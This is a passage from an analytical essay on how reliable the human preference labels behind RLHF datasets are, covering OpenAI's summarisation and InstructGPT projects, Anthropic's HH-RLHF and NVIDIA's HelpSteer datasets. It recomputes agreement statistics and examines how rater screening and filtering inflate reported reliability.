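In an earlier OpenAI project by Ziegler and colleagues, raters picked the best of four texts and often disagreed with the researchers. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) reports that the researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time, but with the raters 38% or 46% of the time, depending on the task. Random choice would give 25% agreement. On a scale where chance is 0% and perfect agreement is 100%, the researchers scored 47% with each other and 17% or 28% with the raters. The resulting model wrote summaries that the raters liked but the researchers thought were fairly poor.

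In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) wanted a model whose summaries were as good as possible "according to our judgments", and they hired raters because they couldn't do enough comparisons themselves. They began by judging many summaries, discussing disagreements with a few early raters, and drafting instructions. New raters then did paid training on a shared set of comparisons. For some of these, they immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept only raters who were fast enough and agreed with them often enough. After that, they answered raters' questions in a chat room, held office hours, discussed disagreements in occasional video calls, and dismissed the weakest performers.

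For each comparison, raters wrote down what each summary seemed to mean before reading the post. They then read the post and used a nine-point scale to record which summary was better and how confident they were. The instructions list six qualities, roughly in order of importance: capturing the essence of the post, clarity, accuracy, serving the same purpose as the post, brevity, and matching its style. The researchers gave no firm rule for trading off these qualities and told raters they would learn this through practice and feedback.

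A content analyst would object to this undocumented training, because another team with the same written instructions wouldn't have the feedback.

The instructions put essence above accuracy but have no rule for how serious an error must be to outweigh better coverage. This matters in one of the published examples, which the researchers picked because it was hard. A woman is anxious about shopping for a wedding dress with her future mother-in-law and about organising her bridesmaids. The first summary covers both worries but wrongly says she is unsure whether to try on dresses. The second is accurate but mentions only her fear of crying and offending her mother-in-law. Four raters chose the first summary and three the second.

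Discussion also raised agreement. The researchers agreed with each other on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest, but on about 95% of those they had discussed. Raters could also discuss difficult comparisons in the chat room, but Stiennon and colleagues don't report how often raters did so before giving the judgements used in the agreement figures.

### What the 2020 figures measure

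Stiennon and colleagues report agreement for several sets of comparisons. The last column below applies the shortcut alpha ≈ 2A − 1.

| Who agreed with whom | Comparisons | Agreement | Approximate alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters with researchers | Summaries from one small model | 77% ± 2% | 0.54 |
| Researchers with each other | Summaries from one small model | 73% ± 4% | 0.46 |
| Raters with researchers | Training data (estimate) | 73% ± 3% | 0.46 |
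| Raters with each other | Training data | 72% | 0.44 |
| Raters with researchers | Main evaluation | 73% ± 3% | 0.46 |
| Raters with each other | Main evaluation | 73% ± 2% | 0.46 |

Raters may not really match the researchers better than the researchers match each other. The first two rows differ by four points, but the margins are single standard errors, so the standard error of that difference is about 4.5 points. A margin of ±4% would fit a sample of about 120 comparisons. Two standard errors either side of the researchers' 73% would put alpha between 0.30 and 0.62.

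All of these alphas probably overstate agreement on summaries in general, because the researchers excluded comparisons where either person was indifferent. (They state this rule for agreement between raters and researchers, and presumably applied it to the other figures.) Stiennon and colleagues don't report how many comparisons they excluded. Suppose it was a fifth, and people forced to choose on those would have chosen at random. Agreement over the full set would then be 68% instead of 73%, and alpha 0.37 instead of 0.46.

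About 10–20% of each rater's workload came from a shared pool, which gave Stiennon and colleagues a sample of comparisons judged by several raters. Where enough raters had judged the same comparison, a majority vote of three agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, up from 72% for a single rater. The researchers still usually collected only one label per comparison, to cover as many comparisons as possible.

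We can also use the gain from voting to estimate roughly how difficulty was spread across the comparisons. If raters had been unanimous on some and evenly split on the rest, voting would have added nothing. If every comparison had been equally hard, three votes would have raised agreement to 78%, which is close to the observed 77%. The best accuracy a reward model could reach against single labels is therefore between about 80% and 83%. From the 72% agreement alone, we could only have placed it between 72% and 83%. The calculation treats a researcher as one more rater, which fits the data because raters agreed with researchers as often as with each other. However, the estimate is sensitive to sampling error. If the true figure for the vote were 75%, the lower end of the range would fall to 76%.

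Stiennon and colleagues write that their larger reward model predicted raters' choices between news summaries 66.5% of the time, nearly matching the 66.9% rate at which raters agreed with each other. But the highest accuracy a model could reach is at least 66.9% and may be higher, so this model may have had more than 0.4 percentage points left to gain.

The researchers tried removing doubtful labels from the training data, but this generally made the reward model worse. Low-confidence labels were less useful than high-confidence ones but still helped, and leaving out raters with poor agreement didn't improve the model. This fits Reidsma and Carletta's finding that models tolerate random errors well. However, the raters had already passed the initial screening, so the experiment doesn't show that screening was unnecessary.

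They also watched for gradual changes in the raters' standards. Most batches included some comparisons between summaries by Reddit users and summaries by the same early model, and the share of choices going to each stayed roughly constant. This was a check on the group as a whole, so individual raters' standards could still have shifted in opposite directions.

OpenAI released the summary comparisons with a code for each rater, a batch label and a confidence score, so outsiders can analyse this dataset further than most. They can look for summaries that several raters compared, compute alpha directly, and check whether particular raters disagree systematically.

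### How OpenAI screened and instructed the InstructGPT raters

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, took on a much wider range of tasks, including requests on sensitive topics. They hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelancing website, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. They wanted people who were sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups and good at spotting harmful answers, so they tested candidates in four ways:

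- Candidates flagged sensitive content, and the researchers compared their flags with their own.
- Candidates ranked several answers to the same request, and the researchers compared these rankings with their own.
- Candidates wrote answers to sensitive requests, and the researchers scored them from 1 to 7.
- Candidates named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to identify sensitive speech. (For legal reasons, OpenAI couldn't hire by demographic group.)

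The researchers made the final choice subjectively, with soft cutoffs of 75% agreement on the first two tests and a score of 6 on the third.

Raters ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, which yielded six to 36 pairwise comparisons per ranking. The reward model's training set contained about 33,000 prompts. The researchers encouraged raters to tie answers of similar quality but dropped the ties before training.

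The published instructions define helpful, truthful and harmless answers, give examples of each, and explain how to choose when these goals conflict. Truthfulness and harmlessness usually matter more than helpfulness, but a much more helpful answer can be rated higher if it is only slightly less truthful or harmless and the stakes are low. In borderline cases, raters should ask which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant.

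This is a serious codebook, but raters used it for the final evaluations. When they labelled the training data, they had to put helpfulness first, so someone trying to reproduce that data from the published excerpt would follow the wrong priorities. The instructions also changed during the project, and Ouyang and colleagues don't say which version raters were using when agreement was measured.

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, also notes that a rater deciding whether an answer is harmless could apply company policy, a personal view or community standards, and suspects that such vagueness partly explains the low agreement common in this field. Yet all 19 raters who responded to a survey agreed or strongly agreed that the instructions made clear what they were supposed to do. Members of their team disagreed on more than a quarter of comparisons, so raters' own sense of clarity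 cannot replace a reliability test.

The same 19 people, about half the team, answered demographic questions. Of those who gave a nationality, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. About three quarters were under 35, and nearly nine in ten had a university degree. There were roughly as many men as women. Of the 21 raters who answered the 2020 survey, 45% were American, 30% were Filipino and 62% were women.

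Both surveys were voluntary and anonymous. They give a rough idea of who the raters were, but 17% of so few people is about three individuals. Neither paper reports what share of the labels each group produced, and nobody can link the survey answers to the labels to check whether, for example, Filipino and American raters preferred different answers.

### Converting 72.6% and 77.3% into alpha

Ouyang and colleagues report that the raters who produced the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time (±1.5%). Held-out raters, who produced no training data, agreed 77.3% of the time (±1.3%). The shortcut converts these rates to alphas of about 0.45 and 0.55.

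The conversion assumes that the researchers broke the rankings into two-way comparisons and that ties don't count, in addition to the shortcut's usual conditions (pairwise percentages and an even split between first and second answers). Ouyang and colleagues don't confirm any of these assumptions. Ties could make the largest difference. If they were a tenth of all labels and counted as a third option, 72.6% agreement would mean an alpha of 0.53 instead of 0.45.

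Either way, both groups score below 0.667, Krippendorff's minimum for tentative conclusions. Ouyang and colleagues nevertheless call their agreement rates "quite high", given the complexity of the task, and compare them with the 73% among researchers in the summarisation project.

Later work uses the InstructGPT figures in the same way. *TaP* (2025), a paper on generating preference data automatically, cites 60–75% as the range commonly reported in earlier work, including InstructGPT, and presents its own human agreement of nearly 80% as an improvement. Each project has thus judged its agreement against earlier projects' results, which came from different tasks and different rules for ties. These comparisons do not show that the data are reliable enough for their purpose.

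OpenAI was still reporting percent agreement in 2025. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), professionals compared pieces of work such as reports and spreadsheets, spending over an hour on each comparison. They agreed with each other 71% of the time, and an automated grader agreed with them 66% of the time. The professionals could declare ties, so it isn't safe to convert the 71% into an alpha of 0.42.

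OpenAI has not published the InstructGPT rankings, so a reader can't calculate much more than these rough alphas. One missing figure is a coefficient for the full rankings, which would treat swapping first and second place as a smaller disagreement than swapping first and last. The percentage of pairs on which raters agree doesn't determine this coefficient. Suppose one rater ranks four answers A, B, C, D. A second rater who ranks them B, A, D, C agrees with the first on four of the six pairs, and so does a third who ranks them A, C, D, B. But Spearman's rank correlation, which penalises squared differences in rank much as ordinal alpha does, is 0.6 between the first and second raters and 0.4 between the first and third.

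Ouyang and colleagues also don't report the size of the overlap sample. They say only that one contractor labelled most comparisons, to save money. The ±1.5% margin would fit about 3,400 independent comparisons. But that many comparisons could come from fewer than 100 rankings of nine answers or more than 500 rankings of four, and comparisons from the same ranking aren't independent. Those comparisons were so correlated that the reward model overfitted when the researchers shuffled them together as separate examples.

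Readers also can't tell how agreement on the InstructGPT data varied by type of task. About 46% of the requests were for the model to write something, 12% were open questions, and under 3% were questions about a supplied text, where an answer is more often plainly right or wrong. These tasks were far more varied than the Reddit summaries, and even for those summaries, agreement with researchers ranged from about 65% to 85% (an alpha of 0.30 to 0.70), depending on the rater and the difficulty of the comparison.

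### Selecting raters by agreement

Screening can raise agreement a lot. *A Needle in a Haystack* (Zhang, Mille and colleagues, 2022) tested 200 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, on judging summaries. Leaving out the 62 who failed an attention check raised the average alpha from 0.25 to 0.41. On a longer task, alpha was 0.44 among workers who had matched the researchers on every test question and 0.36 among those who had made one mistake. Only 12 workers passed both stages. They agreed well with one another, but on part of the data they agreed less with expert judgements than the researchers had hoped.

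Testing applicants against researchers' answers removes people who aren't paying attention, but it also removes attentive people who hold a different view. Suppose 70% of applicants like cautious answers and 30% like bold ones, and the two groups prefer opposite answers in 30% of comparisons. Everyone also makes a careless choice 10% of the time. If the researchers like cautious answers, applicants who do too will match them 90% of the time, while the others will match them 66% of the time. A cutoff at 75% removes everyone who likes bold answers. Agreement between raters rises from 74% to 82%, and alpha from 0.48 to 0.64, although the remaining raters still make careless choices 10% of the time.

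A developer could have the rejected applicants judge the same comparisons to find out what kind of people the test had removed. Careless people would agree with each other about half the time, whereas the rejected applicants in this example would agree 82% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues don't report how many candidates they rejected or how often those candidates agreed with each other.

They do offer other evidence against the worry that InstructGPT merely reflects the tastes of a hand-picked team. The held-out raters came from the same vendors but took no screening test, and they preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3 about as often as the training raters did. They also agreed with each other more than the screened raters did, so screening can't be the main reason for agreement in the low seventies. (The higher figure may not mean that they were better raters, since the two groups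 may have judged different comparisons.)

The researchers also divided the training raters into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models correctly predicted 72.4% of choices by raters in the groups used for training and 69.6% of choices by raters in the group left out. This 2.8-point drop is about an eighth of the models' advantage over random guessing.

These results are good evidence that the models hadn't just learned the quirks of particular individuals. They are weaker evidence about people unlike the raters, because all five groups had passed the same screening and the held-out raters came from the same labour pool. The comparison with GPT-3 was also easy. The training raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model 85% of the time, and people with quite different values could agree that it was better while disagreeing about closer cases.

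Whether selecting raters for agreement is a flaw depends on their job. Coyne distinguishes raters who extend the designers' judgement to more cases, raters who provide evidence about facts or public opinion, and raters who have authority to decide because they represent the public. Coyne places both OpenAI projects mainly in the first category. Selecting for agreement makes sense there, because a rater who departs from the designers' judgement has made a mistake. But if the aim is to learn what the public prefers, the same cutoff excludes some of the views the project is meant to measure. Coyne also sees a conflict in the InstructGPT screening, where OpenAI tested raters for agreement with researchers but also sought people who could recognise what different groups find offensive.

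Ouyang and colleagues write that they are aligning the model to their raters' preferences and their own. They say the raters are "clearly not representative" of the people the model will affect, and they don't claim to have found the right people to ask. They add that collecting several labels per comparison would help identify disagreements where no single model can satisfy everyone, and that a minority group's views might deserve extra weight when a text mainly affects that group. The paper therefore doesn't support citing 72.6% as the rate at which people in general agree about good answers.

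Selecting raters by agreement was reasonable for summaries, because the researchers had a fairly specific idea of a good summary and said that this standard was their own. The practice is harder to defend for sensitive requests. Stiennon and colleagues warned in 2020 that where people disagree about what a model should do, researchers' labels are probably the wrong gold standard, and that developers should hire raters from the groups affected. Two years later, OpenAI used researchers' labels of sensitive content to screen the InstructGPT raters.

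## Anthropic's helpful and harmless data: one label per comparison and few instructions

When Anthropic built its first large preference dataset, it mostly let raters decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, a very different approach from OpenAI's. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) did this because their aim in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* was to test training methods, not to define good behaviour for an AI model.

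Researchers call the dataset HH-RLHF. People still use it heavily, although the models that wrote its answers were far weaker than current ones. Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024), in *Value Imprint*, counted at least 109,200 downloads and more than 156 models trained on it. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, a paper on reducing human labelling effort, treat its labels as the standard that AI-made labels should reach.

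### How Anthropic recruited and instructed its raters

Each rater held a written conversation with a model. At every turn the model gave two answers, and the rater chose one and continued from it, so a typical conversation produced about four comparisons. In the helpfulness task, raters asked for help with anything that could be done in text and chose the more helpful and honest answer. In the red-teaming task, they tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour, such as helping to plan a bank robbery, and chose the *more harmful* answer. Bai and colleagues count about 118,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 red-teaming comparisons.

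Anthropic's researchers began with US-based workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk who held its "master" qualification. About 20 people produced some 80% of the early data. The researchers read these people's conversations and kept the workers who wrote with sophistication and variety, guessing that good writers would also be good judges of answers. They didn't screen anyone for agreement. They vetted Upwork workers in a similar way and ended up with about 30 "select" raters who got regular work. A larger group from Mechanical Turk mostly did red teaming.

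Anthropic's own data gave little support to the guess that good writers would also be good judges. When raters reviewed other people's conversations, how well they did corresponded poorly to the researchers' opinion of their writing.

Raters got some instructions in a pop-up window for each task, and for helpfulness the window linked to a longer page with advice and worked examples. On that page, Anthropic told raters to look for the kind of help a friend or an expert would give, and never to reward made-up facts or websites. In one example, a user asks what it costs to fly from Dallas to Atlanta, and Anthropic calls an exact quote of $317 a terrible response because the model couldn't have had that information. But the published excerpts contain no rule for choosing between, for example, a thorough answer with one small error and a less thorough answer with none. OpenAI's raters had at least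 a rough order of priorities for such cases.

The meaning of "harmful" also changed during the project. The red-teaming instructions were to make the model say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful" things. Partway through, the researchers messaged the select raters to suggest that they ask for important information and count factual errors as harmful, "or just view confident inaccuracy as harmful". Raters who followed this advice used a different definition from everyone else, and possibly from each other.

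Anthropic surveyed both groups about their demographics, and 28 select raters and 115 others replied. Nearly all of the select group responded, a much higher rate than in OpenAI's survey. Of the 28 select raters, 13 were women, 19 were white, 20 had a degree and none was older than 54. Among the other 115 raters, 94 were white, ten were Black, three were Asian and one was Hispanic. Like OpenAI's survey, this one was anonymous, so nobody can link the answers to the labels.

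### What the 63% compares

Bai and colleagues report "poor average agreement (about 63%)" between Anthropic's researchers and the raters, based on about 320 comparisons. The usual shortcut gives an alpha of about 0.26, or between 0.15 and 0.37 allowing two standard errors either way. The sample may have been unusually hard, since the reward model also did several percentage points worse on it than on the full test set. Raters and researchers in OpenAI's summarisation project agreed 73% to 77% of the time, depending on the set of comparisons, but OpenAI had picked those raters partly because they agreed with its researchers.

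*Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lodoen and Orchard, 2025) misreports this 63% as the agreement rate among Anthropic's raters. It is the rate at which raters agreed with the researchers, and agreement among the raters could be much higher or lower. If the raters all shared a standard that the researchers often rejected, they could agree with each other every time and still match the researchers only 63% of the time. If the researchers were unanimous and 63% of raters sided with them on each comparison, two raters picked at random would agree only 53% of the time.

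Anthropic collected some second labels by having raters review each other's conversations and judge the same pairs of answers. Bai and colleagues don't publish the agreement rate. They say it was a poor measure of a rater's quality because people who raised difficult topics scored lower, and because the models changed often, which kept changing the comparisons.

These are good reasons not to rank raters by agreement, but the researchers could still have measured the dataset's reliability by drawing a random sample of finished comparisons, including difficult ones, and showing each to a second rater. A thousand extra judgements, less than 1% of the dataset, would have been enough to estimate alpha to within about 0.06.

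### Two columns of text

The public release has two columns, "chosen" and "rejected", with 160,800 rows for training and 8,552 for testing. Each cell contains a whole conversation that ends with one of the two answers. The interface recorded how strong each preference was, but Bai and colleagues used this only to drop the weakest preferences and treated the rest as equal. Each comparison has one label, and Anthropic's follow-up paper, *Constitutional AI* (2022), refers to "a crowdworker", in the singular, labeling each pair.

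| To calculate | One would need |
|---|---|
| Krippendorff's alpha | Labels from at least two raters on the same comparisons |
| Test-retest consistency | Two labels from the same rater on the same comparison |
| Differences between groups | A code for each rater, linked to demographic answers |
| The influence of prolific raters | A code for each rater |

The release contains none of these. Alpha excludes comparisons with a single label, which here means all 169,352. The last row of the table matters more than usual because so few people did so much of the work. OpenAI could leave some raters out of the training data to test whether its reward models had merely learned particular raters' tastes, but nobody outside Anthropic can do that with HH-RLHF.

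An outsider could pay new people to judge the old comparisons, but this wouldn't quite repeat the original task, because the original raters wrote the prompts themselves. A rater who asked for a bedtime story knew what sort of story they wanted, while a new rater would have to guess.

The accuracy of a reward model gives a rough lower bound on rater agreement. A formula that Bai and colleagues fitted to their results on the helpfulness data implies that their largest model predicted about 72% of held-out labels correctly. By the same algebra that limits a reward model's accuracy for a given level of agreement, 72% accuracy is possible only if raters would agree with each other at least 60% of the time, which means an alpha of at least 0.19. Agreement could be a little lower than this, because a model might recognise a rater's writing style in the prompt and learn that person's taste.

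### What later auditors could still check

Without a second set of labels, later researchers have had to look for other signs of unreliability, such as chosen answers that are plainly wrong. Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues (2024), in *Wait, that's not an option*, used GPT-4o to pick out the mathematics questions in HH-RLHF, drew 50 at random, and had three people check them by hand. The chosen answer was wrong in over 40% of cases. With only 50 items, the true share could easily be anywhere from about 28% to 56%.

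In their introduction, they refer to error rates of around 40% in datasets like HH-RLHF, which goes beyond the evidence. The sample contains only mathematics, and a wrong chosen answer doesn't always mean that the rater made a mistake. The rater was clearly wrong in only one of their three published examples, preferring 3.16 to 3 as the square root of 9. In another, the user asks for z if 23z + 3 = 10. The chosen answer is 0.7 and the rejected one is 2.6, but z is about 0.30, so the rater picked the closer of two wrong answers. In the third, neither answer attempts the sum, so the rater had no correct answer to choose.

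In *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, Song, Watson and colleagues (2026) searched the whole training set for labels that conflict with those on similar conversations. For each comparison, they found the 15 most similar ones, showed a language model each of these with its label, and measured how much this changed the model's confidence in the original comparison's label. They flagged the 8,500 comparisons with the most extreme results, 5.3% of the total. A second language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then checked each flagged comparison against the similar one that contradicted it most, and judged at least one of the two labels objectively wrong in 41% of the pairs.

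The search was designed to find bad labels, so that 41% is not an error rate for HH-RLHF. The flagged label itself was at fault in 32% of cases, compared with 15% for 1,490 comparisons picked at random. The 15% is closer to an estimate for the whole dataset, but it depends entirely on one AI model's judgement.

Song and colleagues tested how far that judgement could be trusted by giving 448 pairs from the test set to models from three companies. Any two of them agreed on 60–68% of the pairs. The three models found contradictions in 38%, 35% and 25% of pairs, so much of this agreement would occur by chance. Their published percentages imply an alpha of about 0.21, which is no better than the 0.26 for Anthropic's researchers and raters. (These were flagged pairs, so they were probably harder than average.)

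The auditing models also used a codebook that the raters never had. Their prompt gave "Harmlessness > Helpfulness" as an example of the guidelines to apply, while raters in the helpfulness task were asked to choose the more helpful and honest answer. Some of the contradictions may therefore have arisen because the rater and the model applied different rules.

Other labels are hard to defend under any rule. In one comparison, a user who has been drinking asks about driving home. The chosen answer suggests trying to drive first as a test, and the rejected one recommends taking the bus. This may have been a slip, because raters in the red-teaming task had to mark the worse answer, and anyone who marked the better one out of habit would have reversed the label. If the data included a code for each rater, an auditor could check whether such reversals came from a few confused people.

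### An alpha of 0.85 on the same texts

Obi and colleagues got a much higher figure from the same dataset by asking a different question. They asked which human values the conversations express and, much as content analysts would, wrote a codebook with seven categories, such as information seeking, duty and accountability, and well-being and peace. Five researchers practised on the data and discussed it over several rounds, then independently coded the same 200 items. Alpha was 0.85, above the customary threshold of 0.80. They then coded 6,501 items.

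If the 200 items had the same mix of categories as the 6,501, two coders would have agreed on about 25% of them by chance, and an alpha of 0.85 means they actually agreed on about 89%. A content analyst would still have questions, because the five coders were colleagues who had discussed the material together, and because the 0.85 describes an earlier version of the codebook, which they later refined to settle some disagreements.

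The result shows that people can code these conversations reliably when they have definitions and practice. It doesn't show that a codebook would have raised agreement among Anthropic's raters to 0.85, because it is easier to agree on the value in a text than on which of two answers is better. Two people can agree that a reply about fracking is there to provide information and still disagree about whether a short or a detailed version is better. Anthropic's raters had to weigh several properties of two texts against each other, with little guidance from the instructions on how to do so.

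### The case for many loosely instructed labels

Bai and colleagues knew about the usual quality checks and decided against them. They hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would give about as good a return as a smaller, more intensively checked dataset. They add that they got their results without sophisticated quality controls.

Those results are good evidence that noisy labels can train a usable reward model. Anthropic had also written a separate set of comparisons to test for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour. The reward model picked the intended answer in 86% of them, while another team had reported an average human score of 75%. These comparisons had intended answers, so they were probably clearer than most of what the raters saw. On the 320 comparisons behind the 63% figure, the largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the raters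 did, as we should expect if the raters' errors were partly random.

The repair experiment by Song and colleagues also supports the defence. A model trained on the unrepaired data favoured the rejected answer in 59% of the comparisons that the audit had confirmed as faulty, so the rest of the data had outweighed most of these labels. Reversing or deleting the faulty labels before training raised test accuracy by only 0.5 to 0.6 percentage points.

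But a reward model can't average out mistakes that the raters share. Bai and colleagues say that raters often preferred answers containing web links that didn't work, although the instructions warned them about invented websites. The reward model had a similar weakness and was confidently wrong on three of Anthropic's test comparisons, each time scoring an impressive but misleading answer above one that admitted ignorance. The researchers wrote the misleading answers themselves, so the model may have done badly partly because its training data contained nothing like them. Still, more labels from the same raters would not have trained it to give polished but false answers lower scores.

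The other part of the defence is that people have different ideas of what is helpful, and a developer may want to include them all. That aim is reasonable, and a strict codebook would work against it. However, a small group of people in one country did most of the work, which limits how much variety the dataset can contain. If one rater likes blunt answers and another likes gentle ones, their choices appear in the released data as contradictory rows, which nobody can distinguish from the choices of someone who wasn't paying attention. Two labels on some of the comparisons, or a code for each rater, would have preserved the differences that the loose instructions were meant to allow.

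The defence is weakest when researchers use HH-RLHF to test models. A few thousand wrong labels make little difference in training, but in a test each one counts against a model that picks the better answer. The three language models that Song and colleagues tested disagreed with the human label on 35–39% of the test set. Where all three auditing models had judged the label wrong, the tested models disagreed with it 87–95% of the time. For most of the remaining disagreements, one label per comparison is not enough to show whether the model or the rater was mistaken, or whether the choice was a matter of taste.

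## NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets: agreement measured after filtering

NVIDIA, unlike Anthropic, bought several judgements of every item for three open datasets, so it could measure how well its raters agreed. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) collected scores for single answers. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) added comparisons of the same answers, and *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) collected about 40,000 new comparisons. After removing the judgements that disagreed most, the researchers reported weighted kappas of 0.791, 0.878 and 0.890, around or above the 0.80 that content analysts usually require. For the two 2024 datasets, they also published the figures from before the filtering, 0.465 and 0.489.

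### From several judgements to one label

For HelpSteer2, Scale AI supplied about 1,000 raters in the United States, who scored each answer from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Three people scored every answer, and two more were added if the helpfulness scores differed by more than two points. Answers had 3.41 raters on average, so roughly one in five must have needed the two extra raters.

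The researchers kept the three raters who agreed most. Scale AI also reviewed the work and removed scores from raters whom it didn't trust or who often disagreed with others. Finally, the researchers dropped a prompt if the remaining helpfulness scores for either of its two answers differed by more than two points, which removed about 10% of the data. Over the whole project, about half of all scores were discarded.

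The same project also had raters compare the two answers to each prompt, on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). The scale has no zero, so nobody could declare a tie, though raters could reject both answers as invalid. For these comparisons, the procedure was as follows:

1. Three to five raters judge the comparison independently.
2. The researchers keep the three judgements closest to one another.
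3. If those three still span more than two points, they drop the comparison. This removed 10%.
4. They average the three and round to the nearest whole number. If the result is 0, they leave the comparison out of training. This removed 22% of what remained.

Wang and colleagues give the example of four raters who answer −3, −1, 2 and 3. The closest three answers are −1, 2 and 3, which span four points, so the comparison is removed. If three raters answer −1, −1 and 1, the comparison passes the third step, but its average of −0.33 rounds to 0, so it is not used for the reward model. The procedure left 7,118 comparisons for training and validation.

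### Weighted kappa at each stage

| Dataset | Stage | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 (helpfulness) | Initial collection | 0.465 |
| | After clearer guidelines, checks on raters and keeping the closest three | 0.706 |
| | After dropping answers with a wide spread | 0.791 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | All judgements | 0.489 |
| | After keeping the closest three and dropping wide spreads | 0.843 |
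| | After dropping averages of 0 | 0.878 |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | All judgements | Not reported |
| | After keeping the closest three and dropping wide spreads | 0.890 |

The rise from 0.465 to 0.706 has several causes that nobody can separate from the published figures. One of them is exactly what a content analyst would recommend. NVIDIA and Scale AI clarified how the guidelines applied to awkward cases, such as how to score helpfulness when the prompt itself is unclear. But a content analyst would then have tested the new guidelines on a fresh set of judgements, with nobody's removed. (NVIDIA later released HelpSteer2's individual labels, on which agreement is 0.389.)

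The last filtering step in HelpSteer2 is easier to interpret because it used helpfulness alone. Kappa rose by 0.085 for helpfulness, by 0.078 for correctness, which is almost the same thing in this dataset (the two scores have a correlation of 0.94), and by 0.041 for coherence. It rose by only about 0.01 for complexity and verbosity, which are nearly unrelated to helpfulness. The filter therefore mostly removed disagreement about helpfulness. If it had mainly removed careless work, we would expect agreement on complexity and verbosity to rise more.

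Wang and colleagues say they used Cohen's kappa instead of Krippendorff's alpha because, among 1,000 raters, the same people rarely judged the same items. But this is a reason to use alpha, which can handle a shifting pool of raters. The choice probably made little difference. If the researchers paired raters arbitrarily, the first and second raters would have had almost the same rating habits on average, and kappa and alpha would be close.

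The 2025 paper also compares agreement figures that were calculated differently. It lists 0.890 for the new dataset and 0.878 for HelpSteer2-Preference, which it says has 9,125 comparisons. Both the 0.890 and the count of 9,125 include comparisons that average to 0, but the 2024 paper reports 0.878 only for the 7,118 comparisons that remain after those are removed. With them included, the HelpSteer2-Preference figure is 0.843, which is the one comparable to 0.890.

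### How random ratings pass the filter

Suppose five raters choose between answers A and B by tossing coins. At least three of them must choose the same answer. If a developer keeps only the three labels closest to each other, every comparison has three identical labels, so agreement is 100% and alpha is 1. But a second group of five coin-tossers would produce the same final label only half the time.

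NVIDIA's raters had six options, so the effect is weaker, but it is still large. The table below shows what happens if raters choose among the six options at random and the researchers then apply the second and third steps above.

| Random raters per comparison | Comparisons that survive | Weighted kappa of the survivors |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 28% | 0.83 |
| 4 | 67% | About 0.85 |
| 5 | 100% | About 0.89 |

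With five raters, at least three must be on the same side of the scale, and judgements on the same side are at most two points apart, so every comparison passes the filter. The kappas treat −1 and 1 as two points apart. Counting that gap as one step lowers them to between 0.76 and 0.82. Real raters don't use the six options equally, which changes the numbers somewhat, but a kappa of 0.84 or 0.89 after this filter is about what random ratings could produce.

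Dropping comparisons whose average rounds to 0 has a similar effect. If three raters each choose −1 or 1 by coin toss, all their comparisons pass the spread rule, and kappa is 0. Three quarters of the comparisons split two to one, so their averages round to 0. Once the researchers drop those, only unanimous comparisons remain, and kappa is 1.

The paper's example shows how the filtered kappa can leave out disagreement between raters. The comparison with judgements of −3, −1, 2 and 3 was dropped because the raters disagreed too much. If Scale AI had asked a fifth rater who answered 2, the closest three judgements would have been 2, 2 and 3, and the final label would have been "the second answer is better". If the fifth rater had answered −2, the closest three would have been −3, −2 and −1, and the label would have been "the first answer is better". Whatever the fifth rater answered, the comparison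 would have stayed in the dataset, that person would have decided which answer was labelled better, and the three remaining judgements would have agreed well.

Content analysts compute reliability before they resolve disagreements, because judgements that researchers kept for matching can't show what other people would do with the same instructions. Analysts usually need one label per item, so they then resolve the disagreements by vote, by discussion or by asking another rater.

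NVIDIA's raters still agreed more than they would have by guessing. Their raw kappa was 0.489, whereas random raters would have had a kappa of 0. The spread rule removed only 10% of NVIDIA's comparisons, but it would have removed 72% if the three raters per comparison had answered at random. The raw kappa and the 10% removal rate are better evidence about the raters than the 0.878 because they come from before or during the filtering.

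The raw figures may even be slightly too low. In HelpSteer2, only contested answers went to five raters, so those answers may have counted too much in the figures. Wang and colleagues don't say how they weighted the pairs.

NVIDIA trained on averaged ratings. By the Spearman-Brown formula, a single-rater value of 0.489 gives 0.74 for the average of three raters and 0.83 for the average of five. Using five raters for every comparison would therefore have raised the value above 0.80 without discarding anything. To measure the reliability of the filtered labels, the researchers would have to send a sample of comparisons to a second group of raters, apply the same filter, and check how often the final labels match and how many comparisons pass the filter both times.

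### The case for filtering

A developer doesn't have to train on every judgement it buys, because the purpose of the data is to produce a good reward model, and NVIDIA's reward models did well. Wang and colleagues trained the same base model, Llama 3 70B, on several datasets and tested the resulting models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 comparisons, each with an intended winner. The model trained on HelpSteer2's roughly 10,000 pairs scored 88.8%. The model trained on Anthropic's HH-RLHF, which is more than ten times larger, scored 73.9%, and the one trained on NVIDIA's first HelpSteer dataset, which had one rater per answer, scored 66.1%. The extra raters don't explain all of HelpSteer2's improvement over the first dataset, because its answers also came from stronger and more varied models.

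HelpSteer2-Preference provides the most direct test of filtering. A reward model trained on the filtered comparisons scored 93.7% on RewardBench. When the researchers put back the comparisons with widely spread judgements, the score fell to 92.7%. When they also used all the judgements instead of the closest three, it fell to 92.3%. In the category that requires telling a great answer from a good one, the total drop was 3.5 points. In OpenAI's earlier summarisation project, however, removing doubtful labels generally made the reward model worse.

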